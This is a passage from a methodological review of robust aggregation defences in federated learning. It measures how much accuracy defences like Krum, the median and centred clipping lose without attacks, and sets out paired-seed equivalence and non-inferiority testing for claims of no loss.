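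Centred clipping limits how far each update can lie from a reference point and then averages the results. Krum and Multi-Krum have no heart-disease scores because they need at least 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, which is five clients for one attacker. Bulyan needs 4f + 3 clients, which is seven for one attacker, so it was invalid in all three federations. Krum has no separate size-weighted score because it does not use the weights.

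The equally weighted trimmed mean and the median both score 72.8 on heart disease because with four hospitals they are the same calculation. Dropping the highest and lowest value leaves the middle two, and their average is the median. The two methods also match with six clients if the server assumes two attackers. Even when nobody attacks, raising the assumed number from one to two therefore lowers the trimmed mean's score on skin lesions from 46.5 to the median's 44.3, which increases its loss from 3.1 to 5.3 points. On breast cancer the loss increases from 1.5 to 2.8 points.

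### Whose data the rules discard

To trace these losses to particular hospitals, Malkani compared each hospital's actual influence on the combined update with its intended share. On skin lesions, equal weighting gives the largest centre only a sixth of the average, although it holds 53.4 per cent of the images. The median cut its influence to about half that, or 8 per cent. Krum never selected this centre, so more than half of the images had no direct effect on Krum's model.

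Krum had a different problem on breast cancer. In about 73 per cent of rounds it selected Canada, the smallest of the six regions, which is 4.4 times as often as an even rotation would have. Canada had only 40 training patients, and relying on it so often helps to explain why Krum scored 13 points below averaging.

On heart disease, the median instead discounted the smallest hospital, Switzerland. It has 30 training patients, about 6 per cent of the total, but equal weighting gives it a quarter of the average. Its updates were the most distant from the others, and the median reduced its influence to about 12 per cent. That is closer to its share of the data, which may be why the median beat equally weighted averaging. This explanation is incomplete, because centred clipping and the geometric median discounted Switzerland about equally, yet one gained 2.5 points over averaging and the other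 lost 0.8.

Giving large hospitals more weight inside the median doesn't solve the problem. To find a weighted median, the server sorts the clients' values and adds up their weights in that order until the sum passes half the total. On skin lesions, the largest centre had 53.4 per cent of the weight, so the halfway point always fell within its share, wherever its value was in the order. The weighted median therefore returned that centre's value for every parameter, and the other five centres had no influence.

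The weighted median lowered overall accuracy by 5.9 points compared with averaging by size, but some hospitals lost much more. At the second-largest centre, accuracy was 43.1 per cent under the weighted median and 74.3 per cent under averaging by size. Malkani also trained the model without each of the five smaller centres in turn. Leaving a centre out lowered accuracy on its own patients by at most 0.7 points, because its data had hardly influenced the shared model when it took part.

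### One defence against two baselines

On heart disease, the equally weighted median scores 72.8. It gains 1.9 points over equally weighted averaging, at 70.9, but loses 1.5 points to averaging by size, at 74.3. Both baselines are undefended and use the same data. The difference between the two answers is the 3.4 points that weighting by size adds:

74.3 − 72.8 = (74.3 − 70.9) + (70.9 − 72.8) = 3.4 − 1.9 = 1.5

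To isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, the baseline should weight clients the same way as the defended run. An operator deciding whether to deploy a defence should instead compare it with whatever averaging the federation would otherwise use.

Malkani favours equally weighted centred clipping as the best overall compromise, partly because it barely lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. That is true compared with equally weighted averaging, where clipping loses 0.2 points on skin lesions. But hospitals that now average by size would lose 5.4 points by switching to it, 5.2 of them from giving up the size weights. Clipping with size weights would avoid that loss, but it gives a dominant hospital much more power to damage the model if it turns malicious.

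The choice of score can also reverse the result. At the worst-served heart-disease hospital, accuracy was 69.8 per cent under the equally weighted median, higher than under either baseline (66.6 and 63.0 per cent).

### Separating lost data from attack damage

Judging how well a defence withstands an attack requires a different no-attack run. A hospital that turns malicious sends harmful updates instead of honest ones. Even a perfect defence cannot restore the honest data, so the usual measure of attack impact can make a working defence look ineffective.

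Malkani separates the two effects with a leave-out control, a run with no attacker in which the hospital that would have attacked is absent. All other random choices stay the same. The absent hospital still draws its random batch numbers in every round but does no training, so the other hospitals receive exactly the draws, and hence the batches, that they would have had in the clean and attacked runs. (The exception is an attack that adds random noise, which uses numbers from the same generator.) For each seed, the total drop then splits into two parts:

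clean − attacked = (clean − control) + (control − attacked)

The first bracket is the loss from missing honest data and the second is the damage from the attack. All three runs use the same rule and are scored on the same remaining hospitals. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked the equally weighted median, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, of which 7.5 came from missing data and 3.8 from the attack. The next table gives this split for the largest hospital or region in each federation, as points lost to missing data / points lost to the attack.

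| Rule | Heart (Cleveland) | Breast (Northeast) | Skin (largest centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal | 8.2 / 7.2 | 3.8 / 18.8 | 10.6 / 8.5 |
| Averaging, by size | 1.9 / 15.7 | 3.5 / 25.8 | 15.9 / 17.6 |
| Median, equal | 19.1 / −0.3 | 4.4 / 3.6 | 7.5 / 3.8 |
| Median, by size | 4.5 / 4.3 | 4.7 / 7.9 | 11.4 / 25.1 |
| Centred clipping, equal | 19.0 / 1.2 | 3.7 / 8.7 | 10.4 / 2.9 |
| Centred clipping, by size | 3.1 / 11.1 | 3.5 / 14.1 | 15.6 / 16.1 |

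These are averages over several attacks. They exclude A Little Is Enough because Malkani built that attack's malicious update partly from the attacking hospital's own honest update, which restores some of the missing data.

The equally weighted median scored almost 19 points below the clean run when Cleveland attacked, but the attack caused no measurable part of that loss. Someone who compared only those two runs would probably have rejected a defence that had worked. The weighted median did fail on skin lesions, where the attack caused 25.1 of the 36.5 points lost.

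"Lost data" is a slightly misleading name for the first part, because removing a client also changes how the rule treats the others. Krum never selected the largest skin-lesion centre in the clean runs, yet it lost 7.2 points when that centre was absent. With fewer clients, Krum compares each update with fewer neighbours and may select a different update.

The median on heart disease shows the same problem. Removing Cleveland's patients lowered accuracy on the three remaining hospitals by 19.1 points with the median and 8.2 with equally weighted averaging. The median's accuracy loss relative to averaging is therefore 10.9 points larger without Cleveland than with it. A no-attack accuracy loss measured with four hospitals can be badly wrong for three of them.

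The leave-out control is therefore the right baseline for measuring attack damage, but not for measuring the accuracy lost by using the defence. Neither bracket includes this loss, because the defence is on in all three runs. Measuring it still requires an undefended run with every hospital present.

### Studies that report little or no cost

Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) present PRODIGY, a defence that favours updates close to the others but penalises groups of updates that are suspiciously alike. They tested it on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer, with 20 clients and three seeds. Without an attack, accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) was 87.89 ± 0.45 per cent under plain averaging and 87.89 ± 0.68 per cent under PRODIGY. The means are equal, but the 95 per cent interval for their difference extends about 1.3 points either way, so the result rules out a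 large loss of accuracy but not a loss of one point.

Their CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. When the data were evenly split, every defended run ended within about half a point of the undefended one. On a strongly skewed split with several local steps and momentum, plain averaging reached 69.88 per cent, PRODIGY 66.15 and a version of the trimmed mean 77.01. Ergisi and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated these runs. Accuracy in federations with skewed data varies from seed to seed and round to round, so neither PRODIGY's apparent loss of 3.7 points nor the trimmed mean's apparent gain of 7.1 is reliable.

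Some of the defended runs in the no-attack column may also have had no defence in effect. Before applying the older rules, Ergisi and colleagues replaced each update with the average of its N − f nearest updates, where N is the number of clients and f the assumed number of attackers. If f is 0, every update becomes the average of all the updates, so any rule returns the ordinary average.

The trimmed mean and the geometric median have identical no-attack accuracy in eight of the ten settings across the two datasets, which would be very unlikely if they were combining different updates. A copying error would explain the matches, and so would a server that assumed no attackers (f = 0) in the no-attack runs, although the captions give f as 3 for CIFAR-10 and 6 for FEMNIST. If f was 0, the 7.1-point "gain" is a difference between two runs of plain averaging. PRODIGY's own score cannot be calculated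 with f = 0, so this doubt applies only to the older rules.

Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, propose an aggregation rule that doesn't require assuming how many attackers there are. In each round, the server weights each client by its estimated probability of being honest. They report that without attackers the method matches federated averaging "across all datasets". Their evidence is the zero-attacker point in plots of accuracy against the share of attackers, an experiment they describe only for CIFAR-10. Each point averages the last 20 rounds, which reduces the effect of swings between rounds, but they don't say how many times they repeated the training.

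All the accuracy tables in the paper come from runs under attack. The backdoor columns are easy to mistake for no-attack results, because a backdoor barely changes overall accuracy. In those columns, on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent attackers, federated averaging has an accuracy of 0.92 and the Bayesian rule 0.91. This difference doesn't measure how much accuracy the defence loses without an attack, since malicious clients took part in both runs, and a much smaller difference could have been rounded up to a full point. The data were also only fairly mildly skewed across clients, with a Dirichlet α of 0.5 or 1.0, so even equal accuracy would be little evidence about federations in which each client holds only a few classes.

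*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) has better replication, but it also doesn't measure how much accuracy its defence loses when nobody attacks. The defence, FedLAW, learns the clients' weights together with the model and sets some of them to zero. The accuracy tables give averages over five runs with 200 clients, but their lowest share of attackers is 10 per cent. At that level, with attackers flipping labels on the less skewed MNIST split, FedLAW reached 92.63 per cent and plain averaging 92.65. Without an undefended run free of attackers, we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from the attack and how much from the defence.

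FedLAW's settings suggest that the accuracy it loses when nobody attacks could depend on the assumed number of attackers. Parsa and colleagues allow at most s clients to have non-zero weight, where s is the number assumed honest, and cap each weight at 1/(s − 10). If the server assumed 40 per cent attackers when there were none, it would have to ignore at least 80 of the 200 honest clients. If it assumed none, the cap would still let it ignore up to ten.

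### Which costs are larger than the noise

Malkani used 20 seeds, enough to distinguish most of the costs from run-to-run variation. The table compares each equally weighted rule with equally weighted averaging. Each 95 per cent interval combines the intervals Malkani reports for the two scores, treating the runs as independent. A negative cost means the defence was more accurate than averaging.

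| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | – | 13.0 ± 1.9 | 26.4 ± 0.7 |
| Geometric median | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 2.3 ± 0.7 | 5.4 ± 0.3 |
| Median | −1.9 ± 0.5 | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 5.3 ± 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean | −1.9 ± 0.5 | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 3.1 ± 0.2 |
| Multi-Krum | – | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 1.6 ± 0.3 |
| Centred clipping | −2.5 ± 0.6 | 0.1 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |

Krum reduces accuracy by far more than the noise, and so do both medians and the trimmed mean on skin lesions. These losses are consistent with the drops of up to 8 points that Fang and colleagues reported for the median and trimmed mean on image and other data. The losses from Multi-Krum on breast cancer and the geometric median on heart disease are only just distinguishable from zero.

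Of the defences considered here, centred clipping has the best evidence of almost no accuracy loss when nobody attacks. On breast cancer and skin lesions, its loss is indistinguishable from zero, and the intervals exclude losses much above half a point. PRODIGY's interval on FEMNIST is more than twice as wide, and the published evidence for the Bayesian rule includes no interval.

Experiments with neural networks would usually need more runs to reach this precision. Malkani's models are linear and each hospital has the same data in every run, so changing the seed has little effect. On skin lesions, the standard deviation between averaging runs works out at about 0.4 points. With the 2-point standard deviation of the skewed ten-client CIFAR-10 federation, 20 seeds for each method would give an interval of about ±1.3 points, which is narrow enough to detect an accuracy loss of 5 points but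 not one of 0.8.

The intervals cover only the variation between seeds. This limitation matters most for heart disease, where the test set has 254 patients and the median's gain of 1.9 points is about five more correct diagnoses. If two models disagree on 25 patients, random sampling of patients alone gives the difference between the models a standard error of about five patients, or 2 points. The twenty seeds therefore show that the median does better than equally weighted averaging on these 254 patients, but not that it would do better on the hospitals' next patients.

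## How should runs be paired, repeated and tested before claiming no loss?

An experimenter who wants to claim that a defence does not reduce benign accuracy should train defended and undefended models in pairs that share their random choices, and repeat this with new seeds. The confidence interval for the average difference in accuracy should exclude any loss large enough to matter. If losses of half a percentage point matter, this can take from five pairs to more than fifty, depending mainly on how skewed the clients' data are.

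### Building a pair

The experimenter derives every random choice from one seed: the data partition, the initial weights, the list of clients for each round, and a separate random-number generator for each client in each round. The undefended and defended runs use the same choices and differ only in the defence. The paired difference for that seed is the defended accuracy minus the undefended accuracy, so a negative difference is a loss. Each new pair uses a new seed.

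If a defence draws its random noise from the same random number generator that picks the clients, the defended run will select different clients from the undefended run from then on. Giving the defence its own generator prevents this. The server should also add the updates in a fixed order, so that rounding does not differ between runs.

Paired runs should also use the same hardware and software. In *ERRAND* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, both runs in each comparison used the same machine. In *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026), Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues noticed that their federated simulator rebuilt its software environment for every run, and that package versions changed between runs until the team pinned them.

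### What pairing does to the variance

Suppose that accuracy has the same run-to-run standard deviation σ with and without the defence, and that the two accuracies in a pair have correlation ρ across seeds. A ρ of 1 means that a lucky seed helps both runs equally, and a ρ of 0 means that luck in one run says nothing about luck in the other. The variance of one paired difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

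because the luck that both runs share cancels in the subtraction. The mean of n independent pairs has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0 this is the formula for unpaired runs. The table takes σ = 1 pp.

| ρ | Standard deviation of one difference (pp) | Standard error with five pairs (pp) | Pairs as precise as 40 unpaired runs per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 20 |
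| 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 5 |

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, expresses the same result as an effective sample size, where r runs in pairs are equivalent to r/(1 − ρ) independent runs. Sharma adds that a negative ρ makes pairing worse than using independent seeds.

When there are few runs and ρ = 0, pairing slightly widens the confidence interval. Five pairs give only five differences from which to estimate the spread, whereas five unpaired runs per side give ten accuracies, so the 95 per cent interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way instead of 2.31. Pairing narrows the interval only if ρ exceeds about 0.3 with five pairs, or about 0.1 with fifteen.

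### How correlated are the two runs of a pair?

Sharma compared economies with and without a universal basic income over 22 seeds and measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. These economies were simulated, with software agents that learn to act as households and a government, so the result doesn't come from federated learning. Sharma suggests that the seed determines which of a few tax regimes the simulation settles into, and that the basic income rarely changes this.

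Pairing runs by seed may help less with neural networks, because training amplifies the change that a defence makes in the first round. Summers and Dinneen changed one digit of a weight and found a standard deviation of 0.21 pp, compared with 0.26 pp when they varied all their sources of randomness. If the first figure is the spread within a seed and the second is the total, ρ would be about 1 − 0.21²/0.26², or 0.35, for two runs that are identical apart from that digit. The same calculation for Morin and Willetts gives 0.45. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Group Connectivity for Generalization of Federated Deep Learning*, cite earlier findings that networks with the same initial weights but different batch orders can end in separate basins, which are regions of low error with a ridge of higher error between them.

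In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) report direct measurements from two public collections of trained models. One contains small image classifiers for CIFAR-10, and the other contains copies of the language model BERT.

| What differed within a pair | Pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier: optimiser | 10 | −0.23 |
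| Image classifier: activation function | 10 | −0.44 |
| BERT, sentiment of sentences: learning rate | 25 | 0.48 |
| BERT, sentiment of sentences: length of pre-training | 5 | −0.43 |
| BERT, inference between sentences, large test set: length of pre-training | 5 | −0.51 |
| BERT, inference between sentences, small test set: length of pre-training | 5 | 0.80 |

Only the 25-pair estimate of ρ is of much use. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, while the interval for the 0.80 estimate runs from about −0.3 to 0.99. These estimates don't justify assuming a ρ of 0.9 in advance. For the two image comparisons, Knopov and Shvai calculate that a new experiment would need 18 and 14 pairs with matching, or 14 and 10 runs per method without it.

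Federated training differs because the partition can have a large effect that both runs share. Yang and colleagues trained with one and with five local passes on the same five partitions of CIFAR-10. The average accuracies under the two schedules have a correlation of 0.98 across partitions, although with only five partitions the interval reaches down to about 0.7. Pairing by partition gives a standard error of 0.9 pp for the mean difference between the schedules, compared with 5.1 pp when the pairing is ignored.

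A defence may weaken this link more than a change in local passes does. A rule that discards unusual clients will lose more accuracy when one client holds all the horse images than when three clients share them, and that part of the difference doesn't cancel. Pairing should therefore help most when each pair has a new skewed partition, and may help little when every pair uses the same one.

### Shared within a pair, new for every pair

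Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, advise experimenters to randomise as many sources of variation as possible, which can look like the opposite of pairing. Their argument concerns repeats of one method. If all k repeats share some arbitrary choice, their errors are correlated. With a correlation of c between repeats and a variance of V for each, the mean has variance

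V/k + cV(k − 1)/k

As k grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches cV. With c = 0.5, a thousand runs give about the same precision as two independent runs.

Bouthillier and colleagues found floors of this kind on five tasks, including image classification and the prediction of molecular binding. When they varied only the initial weights, their estimate was never more precise than one from about two fully independent runs, however often they repeated the training. When they varied everything except hyperparameter tuning, the estimate was as precise as one from between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. A hundred runs with tuning held fixed took 21 hours, whereas retuning for each run would have taken 1,070.

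Correlation between the two runs of a pair reduces the error, and correlation between pairs increases it. The experimenter should therefore share every random choice within a pair and change every choice between pairs, as Bouthillier and colleagues' appendix also advises. But the appendix overstates the benefit because it gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as the sum of the two standard deviations, when the variances should be added. If each standard deviation is 1 pp, the correct figure is 1.41 pp, not 2 pp.

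Each pair of runs needs a new data partition if the claim is about federations in general, but if it is about a particular group of hospitals, every pair should use those hospitals' own partition.

When each run redraws the test set from the same dataset, the splits overlap and their results are correlated. *Beyond Differences* (2026), a study of methods for estimating treatment effects, corrects for this by changing the estimated variance of the mean paired difference from s²/J to s²(1/J + c/(1 − c)), where J is the number of splits, s² is the variance of the paired differences, and c is the correlation between splits. With ten splits and c = 0.2, the standard error rises from 0.32s to 0.59s.

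### Why "not significant" does not mean "no loss"

Suppose three pairs of runs differ by an average of −0.8 pp, with a standard deviation of 1 pp. The 95 per cent interval is −0.8 ± 4.30 × 1/√3, or about −3.3 to +1.7 pp, so the data are compatible with a loss of three points. A paired t-test on the same data gives p = 0.30, so the experimenter could still truthfully write that the defence caused no significant loss.

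An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption. With only three noisy pairs of runs, the test is likely to miss all but a large loss, so a poor experiment can easily produce "no significant loss" even when the defence reduces accuracy.

Knopov and Shvai re-examined an earlier study by Knopov that had compared two training methods with two runs each. The study scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of another. The average scores differed by only 0.0056, but the 90 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043. Knopov and Shvai calculate that, even if the methods were exactly equal, two runs per method would confirm equality to within 0.01 only about 3 per cent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about twelve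 runs per method.

### Tests that can support the claim

A claim of no loss needs a non-inferiority test. The experimenter first fixes an equivalence margin δ, the largest difference that will count as no loss. The test assumes that the defence loses at least δ and rejects this only if the data are strong enough evidence against it. At the 5 per cent level, the defence passes if the lower end of the 90 per cent confidence interval for the paired difference lies above −δ. A 90 per cent interval is used because it leaves 5 per cent on each side, and only the lower side matters here. The three pairs above have a 90 per cent interval of about −2.5 to +0.9 pp, so the defence would fail for any margin below about 2.5 pp.

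An equivalence test also has to rule out a gain of δ or more. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), one against a loss of δ and one against a gain of δ. Both tests pass if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ. Because both must pass, no correction for multiple testing is needed.

A non-inferiority test is enough to support the claim that "the defence does not reduce accuracy". The claim that the defended model is "as accurate as" the undefended one could mean either non-inferiority or equivalence. The stricter equivalence test is still useful because it also checks for gains in accuracy, and an unexpected gain often points to a badly tuned baseline.

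A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to support a claim of no loss. In one of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons, BERT's results at two learning rates differed by 0.40 pp, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.28 to 0.52. The interval excludes zero but lies entirely within their margin of 1 pp.

### Justifying the margin

The choice of margin can decide the result of an equivalence test, so anyone who sets the margin after seeing the intervals can choose the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested ten pairs of language-model designs for equivalence. Five pairs passed with a margin of 0.02 in the training objective, and all ten passed with a margin of 0.03.

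Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision, which for a defence is whether to deploy it. The invented defence that lost 0.8 pp of benign accuracy reduced attack impact by 24.8 pp. If attackers strike in a share p of training runs, deploying it is worth a benign accuracy loss of up to 24.8p pp. This margin is about 0.5 pp for an operator who expects attacks in 2 per cent of runs and about 0.25 pp for one who expects them in 1 per cent.

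A margin can instead come from a measured quantity. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) set its margin at twice a tolerance estimated from its own data. Readers can check such a margin, but it still needs an argument that a difference of that size is harmless. The worst choice is a multiple of the run-to-run standard deviation, because a noisier experiment then gets a wider margin.

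The margin may also need to be narrower on easy tasks, since a drop of 0.5 percentage points from 98.5 per cent accuracy increases the number of errors by a third.

### A comparison with fifteen pairs

Gwardys and colleagues followed most of this advice in a federated experiment with no attackers. They compared ordinary federated averaging with UPGrad, which adjusts the combined update so that a sufficiently small step along it should not increase any client's error. Both are aggregation rules, not defences. UPGrad's updates were up to three times as long as the averaged ones, which would have acted as a higher learning rate, so the researchers rescaled UPGrad's updates to the same length. Both rules used the same client weights.

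Gwardys and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 with two kinds of split, and Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. Each seed fixed the initial weights and the partition, and all clients took part in every round. They chose a margin of ±0.5 pp as the smallest difference they considered worth acting on. Differences in the table are UPGrad minus averaging, calculated before rounding.

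| Setting | Pairs | Averaging (%) | UPGrad (%) | Difference (pp) | 90% interval (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 clients, Dirichlet α = 0.5 | 15 | 56.72 | 57.51 | +0.78 | +0.55 to +1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 clients with two classes each | 15 | 38.94 | 38.71 | −0.23 | −0.66 to +0.20 |
| Pets, 20 clients, Dirichlet α = 0.5 | 10 | 80.66 | 81.18 | +0.52 | +0.33 to +0.71 |

None of the three passes the equivalence test, each for a different reason. With the Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10, the gain is larger than the margin. The gain on the pets may or may not exceed 0.5 pp. With two classes per client, the result is inconclusive, and Gwardys and colleagues say so, although with p = 0.36 they could have written "no significant difference".

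Fifteen pairs were too few for that setting. The interval extends 0.43 pp either side of the average difference, so the test could pass only if that average came within 0.07 pp of zero. Even if the two rules were equally accurate, it would pass only about one time in four.

With all 20 clients present in every round on CIFAR-10, UPGrad gained 0.92 pp over ten seeds. In a follow-up experiment on the same seeds, the server drew only 10 of the 20 clients per round. The difference fell to +0.04 pp, and the test established equivalence (p = 0.017). Equivalence in one setting is therefore poor evidence of equivalence in another, even when only the participation rate changes.

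The gain on the pets was measured with a flaw in the data handling. Each client restarted its random generator from the same seed in every round, so it went through its images in the same order each time, and the software dropped the last incomplete batch. As a result, the clients never trained on 20.7 per cent of the training images. When Gwardys and colleagues repeated the ten pairs with every image in use, the accuracy of averaging rose by 6.13 pp and UPGrad's gain fell from 0.52 to 0.07 pp, which was equivalent to zero within the margin.

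They also tested the change in the gain directly and found it significant (−0.46 pp, p < 0.001). The direct test matters because a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in another do not by themselves show that the two results differ.

All ten original pairs favoured UPGrad. Both runs of every pair had the flaw, so neither pairing nor repetition could expose it. Seeding each client's generator from both the run's seed and the round number would have varied the omitted images from round to round.

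In another check relevant to defences, Gwardys and colleagues replaced UPGrad with a plain average that gave every client equal weight. On the Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10, this gained 0.96 pp over averaging by size, equivalent to UPGrad's gain within the margin. On the original pets protocol, it gained 1.37 pp. UPGrad's apparent benefit was thus no greater than that of changing the weights. The choice of weights also mattered in Malkani's heart-disease federation, where it reversed the median's result.

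Gwardys and colleagues increased the number of seeds after preliminary runs, from five to fifteen on CIFAR-10 and from three to ten on the pets dataset. This is a weakness, because adding runs after seeing results can increase the rate of false findings. They report that the added seeds, analysed alone, lead to the same result, which largely answers the concern.

### How many pairs?

The 90 per cent interval extends about 1.645 s/√n either side of the average, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. It has to fit inside the margin with enough room for the average itself to vary. If the defence truly makes no difference, an 80 per cent chance of passing the equivalence test leaves a 10 per cent chance of failure at each end, which requires a further 1.282 s/√n. Solving for n gives

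n ≥ (1.645 + 1.282)² s²/δ² = 8.56 s²/δ²

A non-inferiority test can fail at only one end, so 0.842 replaces 1.282 and the factor falls to 6.18.

| Standard deviation of paired differences (pp) | Equivalence, ±0.5 pp | Non-inferiority, 0.5 pp | Equivalence, ±1 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 35 | 25 | 9 |
| 2 | 138 | 99 | 35 |

These counts use the normal approximation. Using t values instead raises the 9 and 35 in the first column of counts to about 11 and 36. Knopov and Shvai found such formulas unreliable below five runs and recommend raising any smaller count to five.

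The intervals published by Gwardys and colleagues imply that s in real federations is about 0.3 pp on the pets, 0.5 pp on the Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10 and 0.95 pp with two classes per client. They also varied the skew alone, and their p-values imply an s of roughly 0.2 pp for a nearly even split (α = 10) and 1.3 pp for the most skewed one (α = 0.1). For a margin of ±0.5 pp, the minimum of five pairs is enough for the nearly even split, but the most skewed one requires about 55.

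All these counts assume that the defence does not change accuracy. If it lowers accuracy by 0.25 pp and the margin is 0.5 pp, the distance to the margin is halved. With s = 1 pp, the experiment then needs about 99 pairs instead of 35.

The experimenter usually has to estimate s from a pilot, which tends to give too low a figure. Knopov and Shvai simulated this with 1,000 trained copies of the small CIFAR-10 network. When they used a five-run pilot per method to choose the size of the main experiment, they could certify equivalence in only 60 to 66 per cent of cases instead of the intended 80. Using an upper 80 per cent confidence limit for the pilot variance raised this to 78 to 80 per cent but required about one and a half times as many runs. After a pilot of five pairs, that limit is 2.4 times the measured variance, so a pilot value of s = 0.5 pp would require 21 pairs instead of 9. The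 simplest valid procedure is to leave the pilot runs out of the final test.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend a sample size of 29, which gives a 95 per cent chance of detecting that one method beats another when it wins three quarters of single comparisons. If runs are independent and normally distributed, that is a difference of about 0.95σ. Failing to detect such a difference with 29 runs would not show that the loss is below a chosen margin.

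Very small experiments also limit the choice of test. A sign test counts only how many pairs favour each side, so it does not require the differences to follow a bell curve. With five pairs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value, when all five agree, is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so it cannot reach 0.05. With six pairs, the minimum is 0.031. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, uses a test that reverses the signs of the paired differences in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as large as the observed one. This test has the same limit because five pairs allow only 32 combinations.

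Five pairs allow a one-sided sign test for non-inferiority. If all five differences lie above −δ, the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, against the null hypothesis that the median loss is at least δ. But the test has little power. With s = 0.5 pp, δ = 0.5 pp and no true loss, all five differences lie above −δ only about 42 per cent of the time.

### Several defences, datasets and scores

Suppose a study tests ten defences for non-inferiority at the 5 per cent level, and the true accuracy loss of each equals the margin. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one defence wrongly passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each defence has to pass at 0.5 per cent. With s = 1 pp and a margin of ±0.5 pp, an equivalence test then needs about 60 pairs instead of 35.

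Holm's method is never less powerful than the Bonferroni correction. For ten tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

A single claim that one defence causes no loss on any of six datasets needs no correction for multiple testing, because the defence has to pass all six tests. But if each test has 80 per cent power and the tests are independent, a truly harmless defence passes all six only 26 per cent of the time. Raising this to 80 per cent with s = 1 pp would take about 56 pairs per dataset.

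Averaging the datasets into one score avoids this, but showing no loss on average does not establish no loss on any one dataset. In the two-method comparison that Knopov and Shvai re-examined, the average difference of 0.0056 combined +0.028 on one test set with −0.012 on another.

Reporting more scores increases the number of tests, just as using more datasets does. Gwardys and colleagues reported seven scores in three settings, or 21 tests, and set the Bonferroni threshold at 0.0024. Eight tests reached p < 0.05, but only four met the threshold, all of them measures of overall accuracy. Accuracy at the worst-served client rose by 1.64 pp (p = 0.047), which missed the threshold but might have been presented as a main finding in a paper that reported only that score.

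### Runs that collapse

The formulas above assume that accuracy varies fairly smoothly between runs. Suppose a defence has no effect in 95 per cent of runs but makes accuracy collapse by 40 pp in the other 5 per cent. It lowers accuracy by 2 pp on average. Five pairs would contain no collapse 77 per cent of the time, and their differences could then be so small that the defence passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 pp. Knopov and Shvai warn that such failures can make false certificates far more common than the nominal 5 per cent.

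A few runs without a collapse are only weak evidence that collapses are rare. After five such runs, the 95 per cent upper limit for the collapse rate is still 45 per cent. After 20 it is 14 per cent, and it takes 59 runs to bring it down to 5 per cent.

The experimenter should define a collapse before the main runs, for example as accuracy close to guessing, and compare collapse rates separately from average accuracy. Pairing helps with this comparison too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* compared yes-or-no outcomes with McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs whose two outcomes differ. If six pairs differ and the defended run is the one that collapsed in all six, the two-sided p-value is 0.031.

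A test that excludes collapsed runs shows only whether the defence reduces accuracy when training succeeds. That can be worth knowing, but it would hide the main fault of a defence that makes training unstable and the main benefit of one that prevents collapses.

### When computing time is short

One undefended run per seed can be the baseline for every defence. With five defences and ten seeds, this takes 60 runs instead of 100. Chance variation in the undefended runs then affects every comparison, but the Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid when tests are correlated.

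Testing a few settings properly is usually better than testing many settings once. Forty-eight runs could provide one pair in each of 24 settings or twelve pairs in each of two. With s = 0.5 pp, twelve pairs are enough for a margin of ±0.5 pp. Single pairs in 24 settings could support a claim about the average loss across them, but not about any one setting.

Some of the variation may be removable with less computation than more training would take. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compared two kinds of network in a simulated maze-like environment, paired 30 training seeds and evaluated each trained model repeatedly, to separate differences between seeds from noise in the evaluation. Repeated evaluation reduces the evaluation noise, but only new training runs reduce the variation from seeds. In federated training, if accuracy swings from round to round, averaging the last few evaluations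 of each run can reduce s with almost no extra computation.

An experimenter can also plan to add seeds later. *ERRAND* registered its seed counts in advance, with eight seeds for one comparison and the option to extend to eleven. Testing both before and after an extension gives two chances of a false pass, but running each test at the 2.5 per cent level keeps the overall chance at or below 5 per cent.

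A handful of pairs can still support a weaker claim. If the differences within five pairs average zero with a standard deviation (s) of 0.5 pp, the one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit rules out losses above 0.48 pp. With three pairs, it rules out losses above 0.84 pp. If s is 1 pp, the limits are 0.95 pp for five pairs and 1.69 pp for three. In each case, the experimenter can claim to have excluded losses larger than the limit, but not to have shown that there is no loss.

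## What should a study report about its no-attack baseline?

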